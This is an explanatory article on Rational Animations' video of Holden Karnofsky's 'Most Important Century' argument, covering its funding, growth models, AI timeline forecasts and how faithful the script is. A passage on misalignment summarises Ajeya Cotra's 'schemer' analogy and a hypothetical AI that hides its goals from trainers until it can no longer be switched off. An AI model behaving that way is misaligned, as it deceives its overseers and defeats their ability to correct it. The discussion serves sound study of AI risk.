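# Rational Animations' video of Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" argument

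## What is the video, and who made it?

*Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* is an animated film that the YouTube channel Rational Animations released on 24 July 2022. It adapts "The Most Important Century", a series of essays that Holden Karnofsky began publishing on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He argues in the essays that advanced artificial intelligence could make the twenty-first century the most important in human history.

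The film runs for a little over half an hour. The narrator is Robert Miles, who has a YouTube channel of his own about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Tony Dipiazza designed the sound. The credits give the producer and the animator only as ":3", an emoticon. Dogs serve as the characters (a commenter on the published script called them "goddamn adorable"), and they share the screen with charts of population and economic output. There are seven chapters:

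| Start | Chapter | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | A Very Unusual Time Period | 4:29 |
| 4:29 | The 21st Century Could Be Much Weirder Than We Imagine | 5:39 |
| 10:08 | The Duplicator | 4:47 |
| 14:55 | The Most Important Invention Ever? | 0:58 |
| 15:53 | When Will Advanced AI Arrive? | 4:36 |
| 20:29 | Ajeya Cotra's Report on AI Timelines | 7:25 |
| 27:54 | What Does This All Ultimately Mean? | about 4 to 5 minutes |

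The two chapters on when advanced AI might arrive take up twelve minutes, more than a third of the video. The chapter that connects AI to the preceding material on economic growth lasts 58 seconds.

The reading list under the video begins with two works marked "most important": Karnofsky's series, and a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI might arrive. The sources for the historical chapters come next, including Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output since one million BC and Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technology, followed by a 2016 survey of AI researchers.

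### The channel

Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple since 2016, founded Rational Animations, according to Ascani's later appeal for board members. Ascani posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Writer" and is listed there as the channel's head and main scriptwriter. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

The couple started the channel in February 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer (2021) said its purpose was to make high-quality animated videos "about rationality and Effective Altruism" that would bring those ideas to a broader audience and later raise money for charities. "Rationality" here refers to a neighbouring community, centred on the website LessWrong, whose members write about how to reason and make decisions better. Ascani wrote the scripts, read the first ones aloud and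 did everything else except the animation and graphics, which Biancini presumably did.

Rational Animations was a very small operation. It used an existing YouTube account, and in May 2021 most of the account's audience still came from videos that Ascani had made as a teenager, including one of an artificial neuron built in the game Minecraft. The first three animated videos, which Ascani called trials, were about Bitcoin, the halo effect (the tendency to credit good-looking people with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take).

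In that introduction, Ascani already planned to turn other people's essays into animations, as the 2022 film later did, to ask authors for permission where that made sense, and to credit them or link to the original in the description. A commenter urged the channel to have its scripts reviewed before production, ideally by people inside and outside the two communities, because a badly worded message to a mass audience is hard to take back. The channel did get a review for the film of Karnofsky's essays, though both reviewers it named were insiders.

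The channel's first outside money came in April 2021, a $30,000 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, recorded in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager responsible, wrote that the new channel's videos were "nowhere near as well-made as Robert Miles's" and that it would most likely never produce much strong content. Shlegeris supported the grant largely because of Miles's channel, which Shlegeris thought did a lot of good by introducing people to AI safety and by giving those who already knew something about it another hour of material. A second channel of that kind was therefore worth a try. Shlegeris also thought the founders seemed dedicated and eager for feedback. They spent the grant on equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator. Fifteen months later, Miles narrated their film about AI.

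### Karnofsky's thesis

Karnofsky's own overview on Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*, centers on a feedback loop. He argues that for most of history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources, so growth sped up. A couple of hundred years ago, societies began to turn extra resources into richer people instead of more people, and the loop broke. AI could restore it, since a society could spend its resources on running more AI systems, which would have more ideas, which would bring in more resources.

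In the essays, *transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky is most interested in one kind, *PASTA* ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which would automate the human activities that speed up science and technology. A system could qualify as PASTA without being able to do every human job. Karnofsky thinks something like PASTA will more likely than not exist before 2100. The film mostly uses the more familiar term *artificial general intelligence*, or *AGI*, by which it means a computer that can do the whole range of tasks humans can.

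Faster science matters so much to Karnofsky because it might lead to developments like *digital people*, his main example. These are conscious minds made of software that live in virtual environments. Their owners or governments could copy them, run them at different speeds or reset them to an earlier state. A world of digital people might have no disease or poverty, or it might equally let a few rulers use their control of the environment to make their power absolute. Karnofsky thinks such a population could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time in either case.

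That durability is why the title includes the words "most important". Karnofsky's (2021) companion post, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, describes a future in which humans are no longer the main force in world events and a civilisation expands across the galaxy with its values "locked in". *Lock-in* means that a civilisation's values or rulers have become so stable that they could persist for billions of years. If that happens, whoever shapes the arrival of transformative AI also shapes nearly everything after it.

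Karnofsky does not say that the outcome will be good, or that humans will choose it. A diagram at the top of the posts leads from today's world through transformative AI to a world of misaligned AI, a world run by digital people, or something else. It ends with a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. *Misaligned* AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Cotra's guest post in the series, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, explains why misalignment might be hard to avoid.

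Karnofsky admits that the thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel", and he makes few or no claims to originality. Much of the material comes from colleagues at Open Philanthropy, especially Cotra and Tom Davidson, and from years of discussion among effective altruists and rationalists. He claims only that the thesis is likely enough to deserve far more attention than it gets. He published the essays to draw that attention, or else to attract criticism that might change his mind. An animated film for a general audience plainly serves the first aim and could in principle serve the second.

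### How the script came about

Ascani posted the full script on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the video was released. A bibliography there lists it as Barnett (2022), *The most important century*. According to a note at the top of the post, Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, Cotra wrote several paragraphs while giving feedback, Karnofsky reviewed the text and made suggestions, and Ascani made "some light edits and additions". Barnett also added material that is not in Karnofsky's series.

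The note is more informative than the YouTube credits, which name Barnett as the only writer. Some of the wording in the longest chapter, which covers Cotra's report, may be Cotra's own. Viewers would naturally take the chapter for an outsider's summary, because it describes in the third person what she considers likely or unlikely. Ascani did not specify which paragraphs Cotra wrote, but the chapter on her own report is the obvious place for her to have contributed.

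The text also directs viewers to Miles's channel twice, once for a video about the survey of AI researchers and once for more on misalignment.

Karnofsky and the forecasting report's author were both involved, so the film is unlikely to misrepresent either of them badly. Their approval is weaker evidence that the argument is right, because they were checking an account of views they already held. Karnofsky saw the script containing Barnett's additions, but they don't have the authority of the series just because they appear alongside it.

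### The 2021 grants and the people involved

By the time the film came out, Open Philanthropy had become a much larger backer of the channel than the Infrastructure Fund. It recommended two grants to Rational Animations totaling $285,000, more than nine times the April grant, to pay for animating YouTube videos "about AI and AI risk" and about rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. The grants came from a call for outreach projects to expand the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. A later Open Philanthropy page dates this support to November 2021, eight months before the release.

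Karnofsky was one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives when it made those grants and when the film appeared. Karnofsky (2021), *Open Philanthropy’s new co-CEO*, announced on 15 June 2021 that Alexander Berger would share the post. Berger took global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and several other causes. Karnofsky kept the programmes on pandemics, on risks from advanced AI, and on increasing the number of people "seeking to safeguard the long-run future". The roadmap to his essay series, Karnofsky (2021), *"Most important century" series*, followed on 30 June. Karnofsky handed over the role on 27 July 2023, in Karnofsky (2023), *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, and the Open Philanthropy announcement gave his new title as Director of AI Strategy.

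Cotra worked for the same organisation. Cotra (2021) introduced herself as a Senior Research Analyst there, focusing on AI and on choosing between causes, in *AMA*, a January 2021 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. She held the same position in February 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review on Scott Alexander's blog of her report.

Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the channel's animation, also employed Karnofsky, whose essays the film adapts, and the woman whose report fills its longest chapter. Both worked on the script. The reading list includes another piece of Open Philanthropy research, David Roodman's study of long-run economic growth, which supplies one of the film's most striking numbers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, told its audience that Karnofsky hoped the essays would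 set out part of the worldview behind the grants made by Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, which focuses on the very long-run future.

Overlaps like this were common in 2022, when the field was still small. Karnofsky complained in the series that there was no established field of AI forecasting and that only a few people took part in the discussion. The stated purpose of the two grants was to fund the channel's animation in general, on a much wider list of subjects than Karnofsky's essays cover.

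## What does the video argue, and does the argument hold?

Barnett and Cotra base the script on two claims. The first is that world output would grow explosively if the number of workers could rise as fast as output does. The second is that AI able to do human work will probably arrive this century, and that it would have the same effect as the extra workers.

### Business as usual, or radical change

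Miles begins with science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's catalogue of inventions and discoveries. It starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 694 pages cover the years since 1500. World population reached one billion in about 1800 and six billion only two centuries later. The chapter ends with two thinkers who lived at the start of the industrial revolution and failed to foresee it. Adam Smith wrote in 1763 that the world would almost certainly never abolish slavery altogether, and Britain outlawed it a few decades later. Thomas Malthus expected England's growing population to outrun its food supply, but food became more plentiful.

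Asimov's page counts partly reflect which records survived, but hardly anyone disputes that change has sped up since 1500. Smith and Malthus are weaker evidence because Barnett picked them for being wrong, and many other people have correctly expected the future to resemble the past.

The second chapter names two views of the future. Under *business as usual*, the world economy keeps growing at 2–4% a year, and 2072 looks about as strange to us as the present would to someone from 1972. (At 3% a year, output would be a little over four times as large after fifty years.) Under the *radical change thesis*, the world of 2100 is almost unrecognisable, perhaps with cures for ageing and travel between the stars. Barnett admits that technological progress may have slowed in recent decades. The case for radical change rests on a longer chart of growth, which looks fairly steady over the last hundred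 years but keeps getting faster over the last several thousand.

### The gold pile

*Hyperbolic growth* is growth whose rate rises with size, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Exponential growth has a fixed rate, and every doubling takes equally long. Barnett explains the difference with a pile of gold that grows by itself over one day:

| Time | Hours since start (t) | Pieces (N) | Growth rate per hour |
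| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 AM | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 12 PM | 12 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 PM | 18 | 4 | 17% |
| 9 PM | 21 | 8 | 33% |
| 10:30 PM | 22.5 | 16 | 67% |

The number of pieces after t hours fits the formula N = 24/(24 − t). Its derivative is N²/24, so the growth rate relative to N is N/24, and doubling the pile doubles its percentage growth rate. The pile reaches 32 pieces at 11:15 and 64 about twenty minutes later, though someone who had watched it double in the hour and a half before 10:30 might have expected only 32 by midnight. At midnight the denominator is zero and N is infinite.

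Barnett credits the economist Michael Kremer with proposing that hyperbolic growth best fits the long-run economic data, but *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models population. Kremer assumes that every person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Because everyone can use an invention once it exists, technology then improves twice as fast. He also adopts Malthus's assumption that population rises to whatever number the available technology can support. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, as with the gold.

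The data roughly agree. In Kremer's table, the population grew by 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BC, when it was 4 million, and by 2% a year in the 1960s, when it was 3 billion. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with larger populations advanced faster technologically. But population growth fell to 1.8% in the 1980s while population kept rising, which the simple model can't explain. Kremer's fuller version allows for people having fewer children once they are rich enough.

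Going from population to output is reasonable for most of history, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence and total output followed population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, modeled output directly, from 10,000 BC to 2019, and added random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. In his model the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, and any B above zero leads to infinite output in finite time. The gold pile has a B of 1. Roodman's estimate for the economy is about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so the gold speeds up much more abruptly than the economy it represents.

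Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either side. Miles gives the year but tells viewers not to take it too seriously, because physical limits rule out an infinite economy and very old data are unreliable. The warning is fair, since when Roodman started the same fitted model in 10,000 BC instead of 2019, its median year for infinite output was 1527. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the model's simulations from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

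In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and, apparently as a joke, announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

The main objection is that nobody knows how fast the ancient economy grew. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century, and found very little. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as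 a long acceleration.

The film's chart of world output doesn't help much here, because it is not independent of Kremer. DeLong (1998) gives the same population figures as Kremer, and Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which DeLong cites, go back only to 1820.

A commenter on Garfinkel's post conceded most of the point about data. If the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up between ancient and medieval times could disappear. But the commenter argued that the better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration, and that a theory with several separate jumps needs more parameters to fit the same few points.

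Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that even if history turns out to be a series of distinct "growth modes", a still faster mode could follow the industrial one. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from past modes to an economy that doubles about every two weeks. Karnofsky grants that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and a handful of past transitions is very little evidence for predicting the next. He also thinks his case would be weaker without the historical fit but would still stand, because standard growth theory supports the same conclusion. The theory therefore matters more to his argument than the year 2047, though viewers are likelier to remember the year.

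### The duplicator

The video explains the theory using the duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person steps in, and two identical people step out with the same memories and skills.

In the growth models that Barnett describes, output depends on workers, capital (machines, roads, buildings) and technology. Roodman's example shows why technology matters most. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it to 4. If people reinvest at the same rate, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, to 36.

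For this to continue, some of the output has to support a larger population, as it did in Karnofsky's loop until the *demographic transition*, when richer societies began to have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that growth theory and this transition can together explain both ten thousand years of accelerating growth and the last 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. Barnett points out that the causes of the transition are still disputed.

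The duplicator would restore the loop by letting a society turn output into workers again, almost instantly. Karnofsky modeled this in a spreadsheet for *The Duplicator*. A hundred people produce a hundred units, making a copy of a person takes ten units, and the group has enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each and can make slightly more copies. Growth starts slowly, but the numbers eventually become too large for the spreadsheet to display. When Karnofsky made population grow at a fixed rate instead, the spreadsheet ran for about a thousand simulated years without trouble. Miles says a real duplicator might be enough to bring on the singularity.

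The next chapter replaces the duplicator with AI. Software can also be copied, and it might think faster than people, save its memories and improve its own code. Barnett openly assumes that AI would affect the economy as the duplicator would, but he says very little about this large assumption. A copied person can do everything the original could, but if an AI system does research brilliantly and can't lay pipes or run a clinical trial, people remain the bottleneck. Karnofsky, summarising Davidson, writes that most growth models predict explosive growth if AI automates both research and the production of goods. He thinks automating research alone would probably be enough.

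Other things could slow the loop. New ideas may get harder to find, and the supply of researchers would then have to grow faster than the difficulty does. Natural resources could run short. When Roodman added them to a simulation, the boom used them up and output crashed. Governments might also intervene. Barnett allows for "strict controls" on the duplicator but does not discuss them for AI, and one forum commenter complained that the script glossed over how people and governments would respond. The growth half of the film makes a good case that copyable workers could bring back accelerating growth, but it gives viewers little help in judging how likely that is.

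### What AI researchers expected

Barnett argues that AGI is possible because evolution has already produced general intelligence in human brains, and unless brains run on "literal magic", engineers should eventually be able to reproduce what they do. It is much harder to predict when that will happen. Some prominent researchers in the 1960s expected human-like AI within twenty years.

Barnett turns first to a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The film gives a median date of 2061 for machines that can do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2136 for the automation of all human labour. Miles reads out the wrong description with 2061, which makes it unclear how the two dates differ. The 2061 date came from a question about machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while the question about every *occupation*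 produced the 2136 date.

Because of the mix-up, viewers don't see how odd the result was. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than the first milestone, but respondents put it 75 years later. A gap that size suggests to me that many respondents had no settled view. Barnett tells viewers that the answers were very sensitive to phrasing, and concludes that most researchers took AGI this century seriously while a significant minority did not. In the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the two dates were earlier, at 2047 and 2116, but still 69 years apart.

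### Biological anchors

The film's longest chapter explains Cotra's method, *biological anchors*. She asked when it would become affordable to train a deep learning system that could automate the work that matters most for science and technology. Deep learning means training a large artificial neural network by trial and error. The network makes a guess, and the training process adjusts its internal connections to make a better guess more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times.

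The cost of training depends on the size of the model and how much trial and error it needs. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to size and guessed, with wide uncertainty, that current algorithms were about a tenth as efficient as the brain.

The amount of training is the most uncertain part. At one extreme, a model might learn as efficiently as a child and need the equivalent of twenty years' experience. At the other, it might be as inefficient as evolution and need, in the script's words, "hundreds of trillions of lifetimes". That phrase doesn't match Cotra's figures. She estimates that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years, and that all of evolution took roughly 10^41. By those figures, evolution took about 10^17 lifetimes' worth of computation, or a hundred thousand trillion lifetimes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective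 on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives an even larger figure for evolution, 10^45. The error hardly affects the forecast, because Cotra thought both extremes unlikely.

Cotra placed several anchors between them, which differ in how long a model must work before it gets feedback. Feedback takes about a second for predicting the next word, but might take weeks or years for some kinds of research. For the same number of training tasks, year-long tasks require about thirty million times as much computation as one-second tasks. She assigned a probability to each anchor and combined them.

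Finally, she projected when someone could afford to train such a system. The price of computation fell more than a hundred-billion-fold between 1950 and 2010, and has fallen more slowly since. She also expected a growing economy to support larger training runs. She estimated a roughly 50% chance that the training would be affordable by 2052, the last date the video gives before its closing chapter on what this might mean. Such a system might not be built as soon as it is affordable, and the projection doesn't cover how quickly the economy would respond.

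### Could deep learning get there?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found the script unconvincing on this point, asking why the fact that AGI is possible in theory should make anyone expect it from current methods. Barnett answered with a passage from Karnofsky, who doubts there is any deep difference between "true understanding" and very good pattern recognition. The commenter replied that something else might be missing, even if nobody could say what.

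Barnett wrote that he had asked Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, for concrete tasks it would not manage in the near future. Marcus and Ernest Davis sent a list of things they expected not to happen by the end of 2029, most of which Barnett thought too vague to test. Barnett asked why deep learning would stop short of writing books when it could already write essays, or 10,000 lines of code when it could write 30.

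He also defended the film's idea that Cotra's date of 2052 is a "soft upper bound", because AGI would come sooner if someone found a more efficient method than deep learning. The commenter rightly pointed out that this holds only if the better method is found before that date. If deep learning had stalled, 2052 would not have been an upper bound.

It has not hit a wall. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective finds that progress has mostly followed from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, with no new paradigm needed so far. The largest change of direction came around 2024, when developers began letting models spend much more computation on working through each problem. AI systems now complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so Barnett's question about code has its answer. (The commenter, incidentally, expected transformative AI this century anyway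 and was looking for a job in AI safety. They wanted better reasons for a view they already held.)

### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, within weeks of the film's release. Her median moved to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was that she was now forecasting a less capable system. She had been picturing one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest.

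The calculation also underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra and Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, it grew 10.7-fold a year, which compounds to about 230 times as much as they expected over five years. Most of the error was in the algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than 30%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. The film leaves steady algorithmic progress out of its list of what drives the forecast, so viewers could not have spotted this weakness. With corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030.

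Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One of its measures is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026, she guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra (2026) already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

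The feedback loop in the film's growth chapters has also begun to appear inside AI companies. Earlier in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.

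The loop may not keep accelerating even if AI research is fully automated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the same evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Such an explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up its own improvement even when the supply of computing power stays fixed. The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation, which is still twelve years earlier than the date in the film.

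The economy has not sped up yet. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, and the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2024 and 2025 are a little above 3%. These rates are within the 2–4% that Barnett called business as usual. According to Open Philanthropy, Cotra's original report defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of 20–30% a year.

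## How faithfully does the script convey Karnofsky's argument?

Karnofsky's series takes four hours to listen to and the film about half an hour to watch, so Barnett had to leave out most of the series. In a guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says the most central point of the series is that the long-run future could come much faster than people imagine, because the right kind of AI could make progress accelerate explosively. Barnett kept that claim and the main reasons for it.

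The rest of the series fared less well in Barnett and Cotra's script:

| Subject of the essay | In the script | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why all views of the future are wild | Shortened | Galaxy timeline and reply to Carl Sagan kept; sceptical views and the puzzle of the missing aliens gone |
| The duplicator | Kept | Same machine, same feedback loop |
| Digital people | Dropped | One passing mention of "mind uploading" |
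| Limits to growth | Shortened | "Business as usual" and Asimov's book kept; calculation of when growth must end gone |
| PASTA | Replaced | AGI instead, in a 58-second chapter |
| Alignment (Cotra's guest post) | Shortened | Four sentences, including a pointer to Miles's channel |
| Burden of proof | Dropped | Smith and Malthus do some of its work |
| Biological anchors | Kept | The longest chapter, with fewer objections |
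| Expert opinion | Shortened | Survey kept; warning that there is no field of AI forecasting gone |
| What to do | Dropped | No account of why helpful actions are hard to find |
| Call to vigilance | Shortened | The word "vigilance" without the advice |
| None | Added | Smith, Malthus, the gold pile, Vernor Vinge |

Karnofsky read the script before release and suggested changes, so he presumably found its selection of material acceptable. The twelve minutes on AI timelines also match his priorities, since four posts in the series summarise technical reports on that subject.

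### From the duplicator to AI

Karnofsky coined the term PASTA partly to get away from old arguments about AGI. He writes in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* that this could be the most important century even without AGI, because something narrower would be enough. The film's argument is about AGI, so a viewer who doubts that computers will ever do every human job could reject it without answering Karnofsky's. The script is also inconsistent, because its chapter on biological anchors changes the goal to AI that can automate research and development, which is much closer to PASTA.

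The PASTA essay covers the step that takes 58 seconds in the film. Karnofsky imagines separate AI systems learning to write papers, check them for errors and design manufacturing processes, while "manager" systems divide up the work. No single system would need to be a complete scientist. He argues that today's AI does not set off the feedback loop because people still do an essential part of the innovating and their number grows slowly. If a collection of AI systems could do all of it, including finding cheaper ways to make more of themselves, that bottleneck would disappear. Barnett leaves out this explanation and assumes that AI would have the duplicator's effect.

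Full automation is also the point that Karnofsky (2021) considered the weakest in the series, as he wrote that October in *Weak point in “most important century”*. The film came out nine months later and covers it in less than a minute.

### Digital people and lock-in

The script's largest omission is digital people. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* gives two reasons why a society of them could be far more stable than any human society so far. Its members would not have to age or die, and their surroundings would not have to wear out. Whoever controlled the software could also program it to reverse unwelcome changes. Karnofsky imagines an authoritarian government that programs its citizens' virtual environment to reset if the ruler changes. Outsiders could still destroy the server, but after long expansion into space it might be light-years from anyone who wanted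 to. The same kind of programming could also protect human rights permanently.

Karnofsky gets from fast change to lasting importance by explaining why later generations couldn't undo today's actions. Barnett removed this explanation but kept the conclusion, so Miles tells viewers that today's actions could reverberate "through billions of years of future history" without saying why their effects would last.

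Without lock-in, fast change this century doesn't show that this century matters most. The industrial revolution changed nearly everything but left plenty to be decided in later centuries. Distant effects from today's actions aren't enough either, because a medieval king's actions also had them. Karnofsky answers that the effects of earlier actions were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition, but the film offers no answer.

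A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar distinction in response to Karnofsky's essay on the burden of proof. They thought he tended to conflate two very different claims, about when transformative AI will arrive and about how this century ranks against all others. If AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one, several more of that size might follow before a stable galactic civilisation appears, and any of them could matter more. Accounting for them could change the probability that this is the most important century by a factor of ten, with little effect on what anyone should do now. The commenter wanted people to focus on the claim that AI will be "really, really big".

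Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ and that the stronger one is substantially less likely. In the essay, he gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives at least a one in three chance for the weaker sense of "most important century" and at least one in six for the stronger. The film has no estimate for either.

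Another commenter argued that if AI accelerates progress enough, a large share of all the revolutions still to come might happen this century. This defence doesn't depend on lock-in. Barnett could have built it from the film's chapters on growth, but he didn't.

Barnett left out lock-in, and there were good reasons to be wary of it. In a second post on weak points, Karnofsky calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. According to an abstract of that post, competition between societies might keep them changing even after technology had removed ageing, death and natural disasters as causes of change, which Karnofsky thought could prevent lock-in altogether. But while he didn't want his whole case to depend on lock-in, he told the forum commenter, "I don't want it to be left out as an important possibility".

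### Misalignment and the title

Extinction would make this century decisive even without lock-in, because no human centuries would follow. The film's title, *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)*, mentions this possibility, but the word "extinct" appears just once in the script. In the second chapter, Miles lists extinction alongside wars, famines and pandemics as something that might happen instead of explosive growth. He doesn't connect it to AI.

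The closest he comes is a short passage in the last chapter. He compares the arrival of AGI to the arrival of humans, which "wasn't necessarily so great for the other animals", and says there is no guarantee that AI will share human values. He then mentions his own channel and the need for more research. Viewers learn that misalignment is possible, but not how it would happen.

In her guest post, Cotra explains this with an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are "schemers" who will behave well until they have the job. All three can pass any test an eight-year-old is likely to devise.

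Cotra thinks people training a very capable AI system could be in the child's position, because training rewards behaviour and reveals little about what produces it. If every example of some object is red, a neural network may learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape its designers intended. A system could learn unintended goals in the same way. Cotra imagines a drug-designing system that does well early on because it is curious about chemistry and physics. Once it understands that it is in training, it hides this curiosity so that its trainers won't remove it. It pursues the curiosity openly when they can no longer switch the system off.

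She writes that optimists either doubt that such systems will have long-term goals or expect them to keep one another in check. Her own view was unstable, but she leaned towards the pessimists.

The film's chapter on biological anchors already describes how training rewires a network through trial and error, and Cotra helped write the script. Another minute would have been enough to explain that the same process can produce the wrong goals.

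The video's title fits Karnofsky's essays better than the video, since he does treat human extinction as one possible result of PASTA. "Forever" depends on lock-in and "extinct" on misalignment, the two parts of the series that Barnett cut most, so viewers who clicked because of the title got little about either.

The description under the video wrongly presents the possible outcomes as "a stable galaxy-scale civilization or doom". Karnofsky thinks both could happen. Misaligned AI could wipe out humanity and then build a stable galactic civilisation of its own, and a civilisation of digital people could be stable and horrible.

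### Barnett's additions

Some of the material that looks like Barnett's is Karnofsky's. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky uses the same book by Asimov, though he gives it 654 pages and the script gives it 694. The phrase "business as usual" also comes from that essay. Smith, Malthus, the gold pile and the quotation from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge appear to be additions.

The gold pile explains accelerating growth without changing Karnofsky's point. The video replaces the argument of his burden-of-proof essay with stories about Smith and Malthus, who missed the industrial revolution. In that essay, Karnofsky takes on the most obvious objection to his thesis, that nearly all centuries can't be the most important one. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the starting probability for any one century is below one in ten million. Karnofsky argues that a fairer starting point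 is about one in a thousand, because a galaxy-wide civilisation would probably begin within the next thousand centuries if it begins at all. That is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he adds further evidence, such as how recently AI research began. The two stories are much easier to follow, but viewers don't learn from them how unlikely the thesis looks at the outset.

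Not everyone thinks Karnofsky overcame that objection. In a long critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complained that Karnofsky never defines "importance" precisely enough to compare two centuries, and that he gives many reasons to think our time is special without showing how they make transformative AI more likely. Both complaints apply to the film, since Barnett doesn't define importance either and the references to Smith and Malthus add more evidence of the kind the reader objected to.

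Vinge's words alter the message. The passage Miles reads, from a 1993 essay, predicts "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Karnofsky wrote the series because he thinks people alive now might be able to influence what happens. Miles soon tells viewers that they have a responsibility to make sure things go right, which makes little sense if Vinge was correct.

### The galaxy and Carl Sagan

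The film's ending comes from the first essay in the series, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. Karnofsky quotes a passage by Ann Druyan and Carl Sagan about how small and unimportant the Earth looks from space, but draws the opposite lesson. If a galaxy-wide civilisation might start here, what people do on this "tiny dot" could matter enormously. Barnett keeps the quotation and the reversal but omits Druyan's name.

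In the film, Miles calls it "a good guess" that humans or their descendants will colonise the galaxy. Karnofsky is much less confident. He lists ways it might never happen. For example, space settlement might be impossible, people might not want it, or another species might get there first. He gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%.

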